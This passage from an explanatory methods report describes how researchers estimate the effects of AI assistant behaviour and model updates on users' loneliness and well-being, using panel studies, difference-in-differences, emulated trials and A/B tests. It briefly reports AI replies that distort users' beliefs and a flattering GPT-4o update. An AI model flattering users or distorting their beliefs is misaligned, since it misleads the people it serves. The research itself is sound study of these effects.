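A *negative control outcome* is something that the assistant's behaviour could not have affected but that the suspected confounder could. An event from before the person first used the assistant is a good choice. Suppose 40% of the lonely users and 10% of the others had paid for a dating app before they first opened the assistant. Among people who now get warm replies, 25% had paid for one, compared with 12% of the rest. Warm replies cannot have caused these earlier purchases, so the groups must have differed already. If adjusting for the confounder does not remove the gap, the adjustment has failed.

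A negative control detects only confounders that also affect the control outcome. A break-up last week, for example, could lead to both warm replies and heavy use but be unrelated to an old dating subscription. The check can therefore reveal a problem, but passing it does not prove that a comparison is sound.

*Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. One common measure is the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1 it is

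E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, heavy use is 2.43 times as common among people who get warm replies, which gives an E-value of about 4.3. This means a confounder could explain the whole gap if it were linked to both warm replies and heavy use by risk ratios of that size. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Loneliness is more than strong enough, because it is 8.5 times as common among people who get warm replies and makes heavy use five times as likely.

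An E-value above 4 is less reassuring with chat logs than in many other fields because what a user writes largely determines the reply. In those other fields, few unmeasured causes are that strong. The calculation also does not account for missing users or faulty labels.

### Treating text as a cause

So far we have treated the warmth of a reply as a simple yes or no, but hardly any two real replies have the same wording. It makes little sense to ask for the average effect of one exact sentence across all conversations, because a sentence about how much someone must miss their dog, for example, cannot appear in a conversation about spreadsheets.

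Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024), in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, avoid this by studying style. They were interested in how people edit text that a model has written, for example by making it more formal, and how this affects the quality of the result. Their *incremental stylistic effect* is the average change in the outcome for a very small shift in style. For a single edit with style score f, it is

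ISE = limit, as δ approaches 0, of {E[Y(f + δ)] − E[Y(f)]} ÷ δ

This is the rate at which the outcome changes as the text becomes slightly more formal. Almost any text could be a little more formal, so the comparison makes sense in far more contexts than one based on exact words. The method can also handle a series of edits, where each edit affects what the model writes next.

Researchers could apply the same idea to an assistant's replies to estimate the effect of making them slightly warmer. But the method averages over all the texts with a given style score, so if warm replies also tend to be longer and more flattering, the estimate mixes the effects of warmth, length and flattery. The effect of a small shift in style is also a poor guide to the effect of a large one, such as replacing a formal assistant with an affectionate companion.

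The method still requires the data to include everything that affects both the text and the outcome. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon consider this realistic for people's edits, since people are responding to recorded text. That seems optimistic, because a skilled writer may both edit differently and produce better work.

The condition is easier to meet for an assistant's replies. A user's loneliness can affect a reply only through the model's input, such as the conversation so far, stored memories and the user's settings. A company that kept all of this could generate 100 alternative replies to the same input and count how many were warm. If 70 were, the propensity score for a warm reply would be about 0.7. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so whether this user got a warm reply would be partly due to chance, much as in an experiment.

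But replies to the same input tend to be similar, and one slightly warmer message is unlikely to change anyone's loneliness. An effect over months would depend on thousands of replies, each of which influences what the user writes next. Privacy protections also remove information that researchers would need to adjust for confounding. OpenAI's study stored only labels, not the conversations, and Anthropic's examined each conversation separately without linking those from the same person.

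### What logs do well

Conversation logs are much better evidence of how often something happens than of why it happens. To estimate how many conversations contain a certain behaviour, a researcher needs a representative sample and an accurate labeller but no comparison group. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day and the rates for Claude applied, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

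If the labeller wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% of conversations labelled severe. Sharma and colleagues compared their labels with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. That is good agreement, but a "moderate" case labelled "severe" still counts as agreement on this measure. The 0.076% estimate is therefore best treated as a rough indication of scale.

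Large logs also contain enough rare cases to study in detail. At a rate of 0.076%, 1.5 million conversations include about 1,140 severe cases. At the same rate, the 31,857 conversations in the four-week ChatGPT trial would include only about 24, spread over nine experimental groups. Few trials could measure the effect of a behaviour that rare, but researchers can use logs to see what it looks like and which topics it comes up in.

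These patterns can suggest what to test next. Phang and colleagues found that emotional use was concentrated in a small share of people, a good reason for future trials to recruit heavy users instead of relying on an average over everyone. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with disempowerment potential. This led the researchers to ask whether training on human preferences encourages such behaviour.

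They tested this without users. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the highest-scoring reply using a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are expected to prefer them. This did not substantially change the share of replies that were disempowering. So, at least on these artificial prompts, users' higher ratings did not lead the preference model to strongly favour disempowering replies, but it did not discourage them either.

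## Following the same people over time

Researchers can run a *panel study* to find out whether loneliness or heavy chatbot use comes first. They question the same people in several rounds, called *waves*, and check whether those who use chatbots more in spring are lonelier by summer. They can also compare the same person across waves. Someone who has always been shy is shy in every wave, so shyness alone cannot explain why they are lonelier after months of heavy use than after months of light use.

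A panel study cannot rule out the effects of other changes in a person's life that happen around the same time as the change in use. Suppose someone loses a job in March, talks to a chatbot much more by April and is lonelier by August. The use rose before the loneliness did, but losing the job may have caused both.

### Twelve months of chatbot use and loneliness

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all four. Each time, participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship, regular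 conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. They also completed a broader measure of social connection.

People who felt more isolated at one wave tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next wave. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk said the effects were small and about the same size in both directions. He advised against calling the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be increasing both isolation and chatbot use.

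With the broader measure, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, which rests on a single question about isolation.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which chatbot use is unlikely to change. Random error could also contribute, because a single question measures earlier isolation too imprecisely to adjust for it fully. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

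They also asked about major life events. A break-up tended to come before a drop in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so break-ups probably don't explain the link between the two in this sample. People may not report a slow change, such as drifting away from friends, as an event.

### The cross-lagged panel model

The usual tool for two-way questions like this is the *cross-lagged panel model*. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in which it made up over 90% of the models for such questions. It consists of two regressions:

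use now = α₁ + β₁ × use before + γ₁ × loneliness before + error

loneliness now = α₂ + β₂ × loneliness before + γ₂ × use before + error

The αs are constants, and the βs measure how much each variable carries over from one wave to the next. The γs are the cross-lagged coefficients. If two people were equally lonely at the previous wave, but one of them used chatbots one unit more than the other, γ₂ is the expected difference in their loneliness at the current wave.

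Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that the model's coefficients mislead when people differ in stable ways, because it then mixes differences between people with changes within them. The two can point in opposite directions. Usami gives the example that a bout of intense exercise can bring on a heart attack, yet people who exercise regularly have fewer of them.

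Suppose that half of the variation in both chatbot use and loneliness comes from people's usual levels and half from random ups and downs. Usual use and usual loneliness have a correlation of 0.6, but neither affects the other. Any measurement of use then has a correlation of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) with any measurement of loneliness, and loneliness at one wave has a correlation of 0.5 with loneliness at the next. The model gives

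γ₂ = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.16

and γ₁ is the same. Use and loneliness seem to feed each other although neither has any effect. The reason is that a single score is an imperfect guide to how lonely someone usually is. Among people with the same score in spring, the heavier users tend to be those who are usually lonelier, and by summer their scores have drifted back up.

*Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations in which, under realistic assumptions, the model was very likely to find effects that did not exist and sometimes underestimated real ones. Using the model to study loneliness is risky. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, avoids the plain version because it treats loneliness as partly a stable trait.

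### Giving each person a baseline

Hamaker and colleagues proposed adding a *random intercept*, which is an estimate of each person's usual level:

loneliness at a wave = group average at that wave + the person's usual difference from it + temporary deviation

The model splits use in the same way and then runs the two cross-lagged regressions on the temporary deviations alone. This tests whether people who use a chatbot more than they usually do are later lonelier than they usually are. In the invented example, the model correctly shows that they are not.

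*Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this version adjusts for every stable difference between people that has a constant influence, including unmeasured ones. But according to *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*, it needs at least three waves and does not remove confounders that change over time. Losing a job, for example, can still produce a false effect. The model can also miss real harm. If years of heavy use had made someone lonelier before the first wave, the model would treat that loneliness as part of their usual level.

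*Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* (Du and Yu, 2026) applied the model to 387 Chinese literature students over four waves in one academic year. When students were less confident than usual in their creative writing, their reliance on AI for writing tended to rise later (β = −0.276). The path from reliance to lower confidence was weaker (β = −0.085, p = 0.072). The study had only a 53% chance of detecting an effect that small, so Du and Yu leave open whether reliance erodes confidence. Folk and Dunn also found small effects, which a panel of a few hundred people can easily miss.

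### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them (37.1%) again after an average of 12 months. Two waves were too few to fit a random-intercept model, so the study predicted well-being at the second survey from well-being at the first and chatbot use at both.

People's intensity of chatbot use at the first survey had no clear direct link with their later well-being (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). But intensive users tended to remain so, and people who used chatbots intensively at the second survey had lower well-being. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect effect of −0.03, meaning that initial use one standard deviation more intense predicts well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through this route. The indirect effects of companionship use and of confiding in chatbots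 were about −0.02.

The crucial association is between use and well-being, but it comes from answers to the same survey, so the study can't show which changed first. People whose lives got worse during the year may have turned to chatbots as a result. The researchers reran the analysis with simulated measures of use partway through the year. The association stayed negative but became weaker the more the simulated measure relied on the first survey. Either a stronger effect of recent use or reverse causation could explain this pattern.

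The paper's subtitle attributes the lower well-being to "lower human interaction". More intensive users did spend less time with other people in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (β of about 0.14), so the indirect effect on well-being was about −0.02. But the researchers asked about time with others only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use replaced that time or whether these people had always spent less time with others.

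### People who do not come back

More than half of the original Character.AI participants were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment website, so the team could not contact them. Those who returned were not representative, since the odds of returning were about 37% lower for each extra standard deviation of initial intensity and about 27% lower for each extra standard deviation of initial well-being.

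Losses like these can make it look as if people changed when they didn't. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 in the second. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, so the average could have dropped even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, and this time its first equation included the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, which is less obviously connected to well-being. Another remedy is weighting. If only a quarter of heavy users return, researchers can count each one who does four times. This works if the heavy users who return have fared like those who don't, which is doubtful if some left because a relationship with a chatbot had gone badly.

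### When loneliness is both a cause and a result

Suppose researchers want to compare two months of heavy chatbot use with two months of light use, and they measure loneliness midway. Lonely people use the chatbot more, so loneliness is a confounder for the second month. But heavy use may also have caused the loneliness, which makes it a mediator for the first month, and ordinary regression cannot treat it as both.

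In an invented group of 1,000 people, half are heavy users in month 1, for reasons unrelated to loneliness. Midway, 60% of the heavy users are lonely, compared with 20% of the light users. In month 2, 80% of the lonely people and 20% of the others are heavy users, regardless of their use in month 1. At the end, 75% of those who were lonely midway are lonely, compared with 25% of the rest, regardless of their use in month 2. If everyone used the chatbot heavily in both months, 55% would end up lonely, compared with 35% if everyone used it lightly in both, so the true effect of heavy use is 20 percentage points.

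| Use in months 1 and 2 | Lonely midway | Not lonely midway | Lonely at the end | Lonely at the end, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, heavy | 240 | 40 | 190 of 280 (68%) | 275 of 500 (55%) |
| Light, light | 20 | 320 | 95 of 340 (28%) | 175 of 500 (35%) |

Leaving midway loneliness out of the regression gives an estimated difference of 40 points, twice the true effect. Adjusting for it reduces the estimate to zero, because people who were equally lonely midway have the same chance of being lonely at the end.

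Weighting gives the right answer. It works as it did for warm replies in conversation logs, but here the weights come from the probability of each person's use in month 2, given how lonely they were midway. Among people who used the chatbot heavily in both months, the 240 who were lonely midway count as 300, and the 40 who were not count as 200. This removes the association between midway loneliness and use in month 2 but keeps the loneliness caused by use in month 1.

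The method assumes that researchers have measured everything that affects both the next month's use and later loneliness, at every step. Surveys four months apart will miss a bad fortnight that leads someone to use a chatbot. The method also needs some people of every kind to follow each pattern of use, and the estimated probability of each month's choice must be right. The weights multiply over several months, so a person who makes a one-in-five choice three months in a row counts 125 times, and a few unusual people can determine the result.

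### Imitating a trial with survey data

In *target trial emulation*, researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, then copy each part as closely as existing data allow. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) did this with three waves of a survey of US adults between June 2024 and January 2025.

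They first limited eligibility to people aged 18 or over. A trial can select people based only on facts known when it starts, so an emulation must not select them based on anything that happens later, such as whether they still use AI at the end.

Follow-up should start when a trial would have assigned people to groups. Here it started at the baseline survey, when participants reported how often they used AI. But some frequent users may have been using it for months by then. If AI had already made them more depressed, their baseline scores would include that harm, and a study of what changed afterwards would miss it.

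The two strategies were using generative AI at least several times a week and using it either less often or not at all. *The risk associated with ultra-processed food intake on depressive symptoms* emulates a trial of diet and assumes that older people's eating habits stay the same after the trial starts. Stable habits are harder to assume for AI use, because 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who returned for follow-up had stopped using chatbots within about a year.

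The outcome was the PHQ-9 depression score at follow-up. The last step, adjustment, has to substitute for random assignment. Perlis and colleagues adjusted using weights, which do not remove any unmeasured differences, however carefully researchers handle the other steps.

Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the others on the 27-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. The same team's one-time survey, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), had found that greater use was associated with more depressive symptoms. HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* reports the survey's estimate that daily users scored 1.08 higher than people who did not use AI. The two studies compare different groups, but HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*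 quotes the team's conclusion that earlier one-time findings may have come from confounding.

The result is some evidence against a large average effect, but it provides little evidence about rare harm, which barely changes an average. The team also looked for groups with different effects and found none, though only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the baseline survey (16.3%) returned for follow-up.

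### Use is not behaviour

None of these studies estimates the effect of a particular assistant behaviour. Folk and Dunn asked how often people used chatbots socially, and Perlis and colleagues asked about generative AI of any kind, including for work and school. Zhang and colleagues also asked how people related to their chatbots, but not what the chatbots said. Even if heavy use did make people lonelier, a company would not know whether to make its model less warm, stop it from pressing people to stay when they say goodbye, or limit the time people spend with it.

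*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, comes closer to measuring the chatbot's behaviour by asking students how supported they feel by it. But that feeling depends on the student as well as on the replies, and a lonely student may find the same message more or less comforting than other students do.

To study an assistant's behaviour this way, researchers would need to label what it said between survey waves, link those labels to each person's answers, and know when the model changed. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's internal records, so they could not tell whether the company had altered its chatbots' behaviour during the study.

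## Model updates and removals as natural experiments

When a company changes or withdraws a model, many users get a different assistant on the same day, and the date doesn't depend on what is happening in their lives. This avoids the main problem with conversation logs, which is that the assistant's replies depend on what the user wrote. Researchers can treat such a change as a *natural experiment*, meaning a change they did not make but can study as if it were an experiment.

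The simplest method is to compare the same users before and after the change. This assumes that nothing else altered their outcomes, which is doubtful if, for example, the update coincides with the start of the university term. An *interrupted time series* extends the earlier trend past the update and measures how far the outcome departs from it. This accounts for a steady rise or fall already under way, but not for another event in the same week.

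### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

*Difference-in-differences* uses a group that the update did not reach to estimate what would have happened without it:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose a companion app makes its characters colder in one country in September but not in another. The table shows the share of users in each country who are lonely.

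| | August | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the update | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Country without it | 24% | 28% | +4 points |
| Gap between countries | 6 points | 8 points | +2 points |

A before-and-after comparison would put the update's effect at six points, and a comparison of the two countries in October would put it at eight. Difference-in-differences puts it at two. The first country was lonelier to begin with, but that gap is present in both months and cancels out.

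The result depends on the *parallel-trends assumption*, which is that without the update both groups would have changed by the same amount on average:

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | affected] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | unaffected]

Here Y(0) is a user's outcome without the update. If the first country has more students, and the new term alone would have raised loneliness there by six points, the update had no effect. The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or proportions. Loneliness in the second country rose by four points, or one-sixth. If loneliness in the first country would have risen by the same proportion without the update, it would have reached 35%, and the effect is one point instead of two.

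With data from many weeks, researchers can run an *event study*, which estimates a separate difference for each week before and after the update. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) gives the usual regression, which in plain terms is

outcome = person's usual level + effect of the calendar week + Σ βₑ × (1 if the person is e weeks from their update, otherwise 0) + error

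*Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* leaves the week before the update out of the sum, so each β is a difference relative to that week. The βs for earlier weeks should be close to zero. If they climb steadily, the groups were already diverging before the update. The later βs show whether an effect appears at once, builds up or fades, which helps distinguish a week of anger from lasting loneliness.

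Flat trends before the change support the parallel trends assumption but don't prove it. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) explains that the assumption can't be tested when everyone affected gets the change at the same time, because nobody can observe how they would have fared without it.

### Grief after Replika and GPT-5

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of two such changes by De Freitas and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than the model it replaced.

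The team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

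Boles mentions no forum that was unaffected by the changes. Neither product can serve as a control for the other, because both sets of users lost something, two and a half years apart. The 12-point difference between the two rises measures how much stronger the Replika reaction was, not the effect of either change.

The lack of a comparison group hardly matters for judging whether the changes set off the complaints. Negative posts in the Replika forums nearly tripled within a month, and a change of season is a poor explanation for people writing that their companion has gone. A comparison group matters more for outcomes such as depression, which can also vary with the news or the time of year.

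A bigger difficulty is that forum posts may not represent users as a whole. Suppose the Replika forums had 1,000 posts before the removal, 130 of them negative. If the people who wrote those 130 then wrote four times as many, and everyone else posted as before, 520 of 1,390 posts would be negative, or 37%. This would account for almost all of the observed rise, even if no more people were unhappy. Researchers could check this by following the same accounts before and after the removal and counting people instead of posts, though they would still miss users who never post. De Freitas expects Reddit users to react more strongly than average.

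The choice of measure matters too. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) also compared comments before and after the GPT-5 release and found that the average sentiment score fell only from 0.479 to 0.435. The average could change this little even if a minority of commenters were very upset.

### Nineteen disruptions with comparison forums

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 occasions on which a platform changed or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. They could analyse 19 of them, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums. For each event they took the 90 days before and the 14 days after, and they collected the same days from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Their model is an interrupted time series with comparison groups added:

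expected score on a day = forum's baseline + earlier trend + movements shared with the comparison forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's entire change. This model instead estimates how closely each companion forum tends to move with the comparison forums and subtracts only the change that this relationship predicts.

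At an average disruption, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by 10.1%, and the odds of language associated with stress rose by 5.8%. The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. These changes are modest. For example, if 2% of posts contained suicidal language beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. Do and colleagues found no clear average rise in loneliness or depression.

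Compared with milder changes, disruptions that removed or severely restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, multiplied the odds of suicidal language by a further 1.46. Disruptions in which the platform offered no practical help, such as a way to export old chats, multiplied the odds of lonely language by a further 1.49. Because there were only 19 events to compare, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.08.

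The average effect is probably larger than that of an ordinary update, because the team included an event only if users had completely lost access to a companion or there was a record of users reacting badly. This left out updates that nobody minded.

The language measures can also be wrong, because the classifiers rely on words and short phrases and were trained on posts from forums such as r/SuicideWatch. A user who writes that a company "killed" their companion could be flagged as suicidal when they are not. Such mistakes would become more common just after a removal, so they would look like harm caused by it.

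### Does distress at a removal show harm?

We could measure exactly how much distress a removal causes and still not know whether the companion had been good or bad for people. The table gives invented loneliness scores from 0 to 10 for two Replika users.

| User | Before using Replika | While using it | First month after the removal | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
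| Farid | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The removal raises both scores by two points, although Replika had made Erin lonelier and Farid less lonely. Researchers who collect data only in the weeks around the removal would have just the two middle columns and could not tell these users apart. Erin's reaction may be a sign of dependence, while Farid may simply miss something that helped him.

Grief over losing an AI companion could reflect either dependence or better well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. Only a beloved pet ranked higher. Few people would take someone's grief for a dog as evidence that the dog had harmed them. Still, the distress caused by a removal is real, and companies should weigh it when deciding how to withdraw a model.

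To fill in the first column, researchers need data from before people had a companion. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took such data from Reddit. They found 3,451 people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" in the main Replika forum, and collected everything they posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They compared them with people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither.

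The team matched 1,984 Replika users to comparison users on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, then used difference-in-differences. The share of posts with lonely language rose by 0.44 to 0.58 more among Replika users than in the three comparison groups, and the share with suicidal language rose by 0.61 to 1.39 more (both apparently in percentage points). Replika users' language about grief became more positive relative to the two groups who used other AI, but not relative to people who posted about neither Replika nor other AI.

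These results come closer to measuring the effect of having a companion, but people chose when to join a Replika forum, so the event is no longer a sudden change from outside. If break-ups led people both to try Replika and to write about loneliness, the two groups' trends would have diverged even without Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked that earlier trends were parallel, but that check would miss a break-up in the same week as the first post.

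People may also have used Replika for months before first posting about it, so the "before" year may include some of that use. The posts that identified the Replika users date from January 2023 to February 2025, a period that includes the removal of erotic roleplay. Some people may have first posted to protest the removal, and for them the estimate combines the effect of having a companion with the effect of losing part of it.

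### Different doses of the same update

Most updates reach everyone at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group. Google's Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes using the fact that models are better at some tasks than others and improve unevenly. If an update improves coding more than fiction, programmers get a larger dose of improvement than novelists do. The method first calculates the quality each user experiences:

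Qᵢₜ = Σ_c wᵢ_c × q_c,v(t)

Here wᵢ_c is the share of user i's earlier activity that fell into task category c, and q_c,v(t) is the rated quality of the version in use at time t on that kind of task. The next step subtracts the average quality among all users of the same version. A regression then relates this centred score to engagement:

log-odds of being active = f(centred quality) + version effect + week effect + user's usual level + user's characteristics

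The version effect absorbs anything an update brings to all users equally, such as press coverage and advertising. The task shares stay fixed at their values from the first seven weeks. If they changed as users moved towards improved tasks, the measure of what users received from the update would include their response to it.

Tribbia tested the method on simulated data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three model versions, with a built-in effect of 1.0 on the log-odds scale. The method recovered 81% to 88% of that effect. Much of the shortfall arose because seven weeks of activity measure someone's usual tasks imprecisely. The standard correction for this, dividing the estimate of 0.876 by a reliability of 0.861, gave 1.017. A simple model without version effects recovered 63% of the effect, and one that kept updating the task shares recovered 62%.

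The correction made some estimates worse. For session length, the uncorrected estimate was 0.396, close to the true effect of 0.400, but the correction raised it to 0.459. For the risk that users would leave, the uncorrected estimate already overstated the effect, at −0.817 instead of −0.600, and the correction moved it to −0.949. An analyst working with real data would not know the true effect, so they would need another basis for deciding whether to apply the correction.

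The comparison also resembles difference-in-differences less than the idea of a dose suggests. In the simulated data, coding quality rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and creative writing quality from 2.79 to 3.77. Average quality rises from 3.36 to 4.28 for someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on writing, and from 2.93 to 3.90 for someone with the opposite mix. Their gains are nearly equal, at 0.92 and 0.97, but the programmer gets better answers from every version. The method therefore relies heavily on comparing programmers with writers, who may differ in many other ways.

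The method assumes that, among users with the same recorded characteristics on the same version, task mix is related to engagement only through quality. That would be false if programmers used an assistant more each month because their employers required it. The simulation shows that the calculation works when the assumption holds, but it cannot test whether the assumption holds for real users, because Tribbia generated the data to satisfy it.

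The method also measures quality and engagement, not how an assistant treats people or how well they live. A company could adapt it by rating the model's warmth on each topic instead of its quality, and surveying users about loneliness instead of measuring their engagement. An update that made the model warmer would affect people who discuss relationships more than people who discuss spreadsheets. But people who discuss relationships are also more likely to be going through a break-up, so the key assumption would be even harder to defend.

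### One update, many changes

A new model version rarely changes only one behaviour. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in its abilities as well as its warmth, and users lost access to a model they knew. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back, raise the limits on GPT-5's reasoning mode and show users which model was answering, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The 30 days after the launch therefore include several changes, some of them in opposite directions. Comparing users before and after the launch estimates the combined effect of these changes and can't show how much of it came from reduced warmth.

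Users also make their own changes after an update. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that some people responded to updates by writing instructions to preserve their companion's personality or by moving it to another company's platform. Their loneliness after an update therefore reflects both the company's changes and how well these efforts worked.

A change that is reversed and then repeated gives stronger evidence than a single change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it after protests, and later retired it from regular use in ChatGPT. If distress rose at both removals and fell at the restoration, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But after the first removal people knew that a second was possible, and some may have prepared for it or already left. Other changes are too brief to show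 effects that take months to develop, such as the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI quickly withdrew.

A staggered rollout gives researchers a comparison group, because some places get the update before others. But researchers need to know when people actually got the update. The platform in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) tested its AI feature for months before the full launch, so AI was already in use just before the launch. The study's interrupted time series therefore dates the change from the start of the tests.

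Staggered rollouts can also mislead a standard regression, because it may compare people who have just received the update with people who already had it. Suppose an update raises loneliness by one point in its first month and by two more in its second. Country A gets it in January and country B in February. During February, loneliness rises by one point in B and by two in A. Subtracting A's change from B's gives −1, so the update appears to reduce loneliness when it actually increases it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of an AI coding tool, avoids this kind of error with a method designed for staggered adoption. Such methods estimate what would have happened without the change using only people who do not yet have it.

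Outages change people's access to an assistant but not how it behaves, so they help answer a different question. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares stock trading in each five-minute interval of 21 full ChatGPT outages with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. A company could use the same design to see whether users feel distressed when the assistant is down, or contact a friend instead. That would be a fairly direct test of dependence, but an outage of a few hours cannot show what months without an assistant would do. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted four weeks, and other countries can serve as a comparison.

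Outages and staggered rollouts can't separate the effect of warmth from the effects of other changes in the same update, unless the company releases the changes at different times. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose instead using the random differences between replies from a single version. If the company logs two more pieces of information about each interaction, researchers can treat these differences as many small experiments and estimate the effect of a single feature of the replies, such as warmth.

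## Randomised tests on live products

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to either a new version of its model or the current one. A break-up may still change how someone talks to the assistant, but it can't change which group, or *arm*, they are in.

### From assignment to decision

Meta tested its AI characters in the usual way. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic, kept the current model for another 10%, and compared the two groups over seven days.

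Companies assign each user, rather than each message, to a version of the assistant because most of the outcomes they care about are measured per user. If the version changed from one message to the next, nobody could tell which version had brought a user back the next day or made them less lonely.

The analysis has to treat users as the units too. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, randomly assigned users of Meta's AI chatbot to one of three models and counted how many replies received a heart emoji. With the ordinary model the rate was 0.1%, and with a moderately changed model it was 9.7% higher in relative terms (p = 0.034). That p-value treats a million prompts in each arm as independent. But some people give hearts freely and others never do, so ten prompts from one person carry less information than ten prompts from ten people. The usual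 correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's reactions. If each user sent ten prompts and the correlation were 0.05, the variance would be 45% larger and the p-value would rise to about 0.08. The third model raised the rate by 28%, which would easily survive the same correction.

Many of the users a company assigns never open the app during the test, and including them only adds noise. Companies therefore log when each user is first exposed and analyse only exposed users. Counting users from their first message is safe because the model can't have influenced them before it replies. Counting only people who send ten messages could bias the comparison, since the version they use may affect who gets that far. Companies can check for errors by comparing the number of exposed users in each arm. If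 an even split produces 10,000 in one arm and 9,500 in the other, the assignment or the logging is probably faulty, because a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tests.

The main result is a difference between two averages. Suppose 40.0% of 100,000 users return the next day with the old model and 40.6% of another 100,000 return with the new one. The effect is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.0. A company might decide in advance to launch the new model if the whole interval is above zero and no *guardrail* measure, such as the rate of unsafe replies, gets clearly worse. Under such a rule, unmeasured outcomes don't affect the decision.

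### Memory, other accounts and heavy users

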